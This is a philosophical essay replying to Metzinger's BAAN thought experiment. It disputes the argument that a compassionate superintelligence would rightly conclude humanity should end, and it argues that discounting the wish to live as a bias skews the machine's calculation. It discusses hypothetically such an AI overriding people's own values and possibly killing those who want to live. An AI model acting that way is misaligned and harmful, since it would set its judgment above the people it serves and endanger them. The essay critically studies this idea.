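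Center on Long-Term Risk's *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment* stresses that Metzinger offers the story as a tool for thinking, not a prediction. The story shows that a mind could want humanity to end out of compassion, without the errors or strange goals that usually explain such a wish in fiction about machines.

Metzinger concedes that step 1 may be false, or that meditation, drugs or changes to our brains could make it false for humans. Psychologists who ask people how they feel at random moments mostly find them in mildly good moods, which is some evidence against step 1 for humans. The evidence about other animals is more worrying. Knutsson cites two experts who rated the lives of farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10 and gave caged hens −8 and −7.

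Step 4 is true, but nobody can enjoy not existing either. Step 4 supports step 5 only if we already think that most lives are bad, or that missing out on happiness doesn't matter. Even if step 5 is right about future beings, we can't yet conclude anything from it about people who exist now and want to go on living.

### Whether wanting to exist is a bias

A bias is a departure from some standard. For bathroom scales that always read two kilograms too high, the standard is the person's real weight. Metzinger's existence bias could depart from the facts or from some standard of value, and he seems to have both in mind.

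A bias about the facts is easy to understand. Suppose a woman wants to live because she believes she is happy most of the time, but her diary shows that she was miserable on 300 days of the past year. Her wish to live may have distorted her memory. If happiness was her only reason for living, the diary gives her grounds to reconsider by her own standard.

Metzinger mentions a hypothesis, discussed by the philosopher Bruno Contestabile, that no world contains more good than bad and that people who think otherwise have a distorted view. If a researcher discounts every report of a happy life because the person giving it wants to live, no report could count against the hypothesis. The woman's diary is better evidence because it could have shown that she was happy.

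But wanting to live for its own sake involves no claim about how happy one is. Metzinger writes that "we will simply do almost anything to prolong our own existence", even when doing so may violate the requirements of rationality. This is an exaggeration, since many people refuse treatment and the public ranks some states of health below death. As a criticism of the wish to live, it also assumes that the wish conflicts with something reason requires.

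He can't appeal to independent facts about value, because he denies that there are any. "Normative sentences have no truth-values," he writes. The machine is supposed to derive its standard from our own values, by finding priorities among them that we hadn't noticed and looking for the best way to make them consistent.

If so, we can ask why the wish to exist isn't one of the values it has to fit in. Suppose that the happiness in a man's future is worth 30 to him and the suffering −40, and that he values staying alive for its own sake at 20. The total is 10, so by his own values he should go on living. If the machine removes the 20 as a bias, the total becomes −10, and by that count he would be better off dead. The total changed because the machine left out something he cares about, not because it found more suffering.

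Metzinger's reason for not counting it is that evolution built it into our nervous systems. But evolution also gave us our dislike of pain. Imagine a second machine that values existence and regards our horror of suffering as a "comfort bias", left over from animals that needed pain to keep them away from fires. It would ignore the −40 and advise the man to live as long as possible, in any condition. Street's argument about evolved judgements casts the same doubt on both attitudes, so it gives us no reason to trust one machine more than the other.

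Metzinger could reply that anyone who feels pain can recognise that it is bad, whereas the wish to exist is only an urge to keep existing. This is plausible, since most people find it easier to doubt that they need to live for ever than to doubt that agony is bad while they are in it. But the reply shows at most that suffering matters, not that nothing else does or that a person who accepts some suffering to go on living is mistaken.

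The same demand applies to anyone who thinks the machine is the one making a mistake. Metzinger says that a fully rational superintelligence would have no problem ending its own existence if it saw good reasons to, or no positive reasons to continue. A mind that doesn't value its own existence isn't irrational for that reason, any more than the archivist program is, though a critic may find his claim chilling. Metzinger goes too far only if he means that a rational mind *couldn't* want to exist for its own sake.

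People who call the machine's values destructive could be worried about different things. If it killed people who want to live, their wishes would be reason enough to resist. If it only gave advice, and everyone freely stopped having children, the objection would have to be that an empty world lacks something good. Metzinger predicts that humans would go to war with the machine in any case, and he asks how we would argue with it if it gently explained its findings. We could start by asking for its evidence about how much we suffer, and then ask it to recalculate with our wish to live included.
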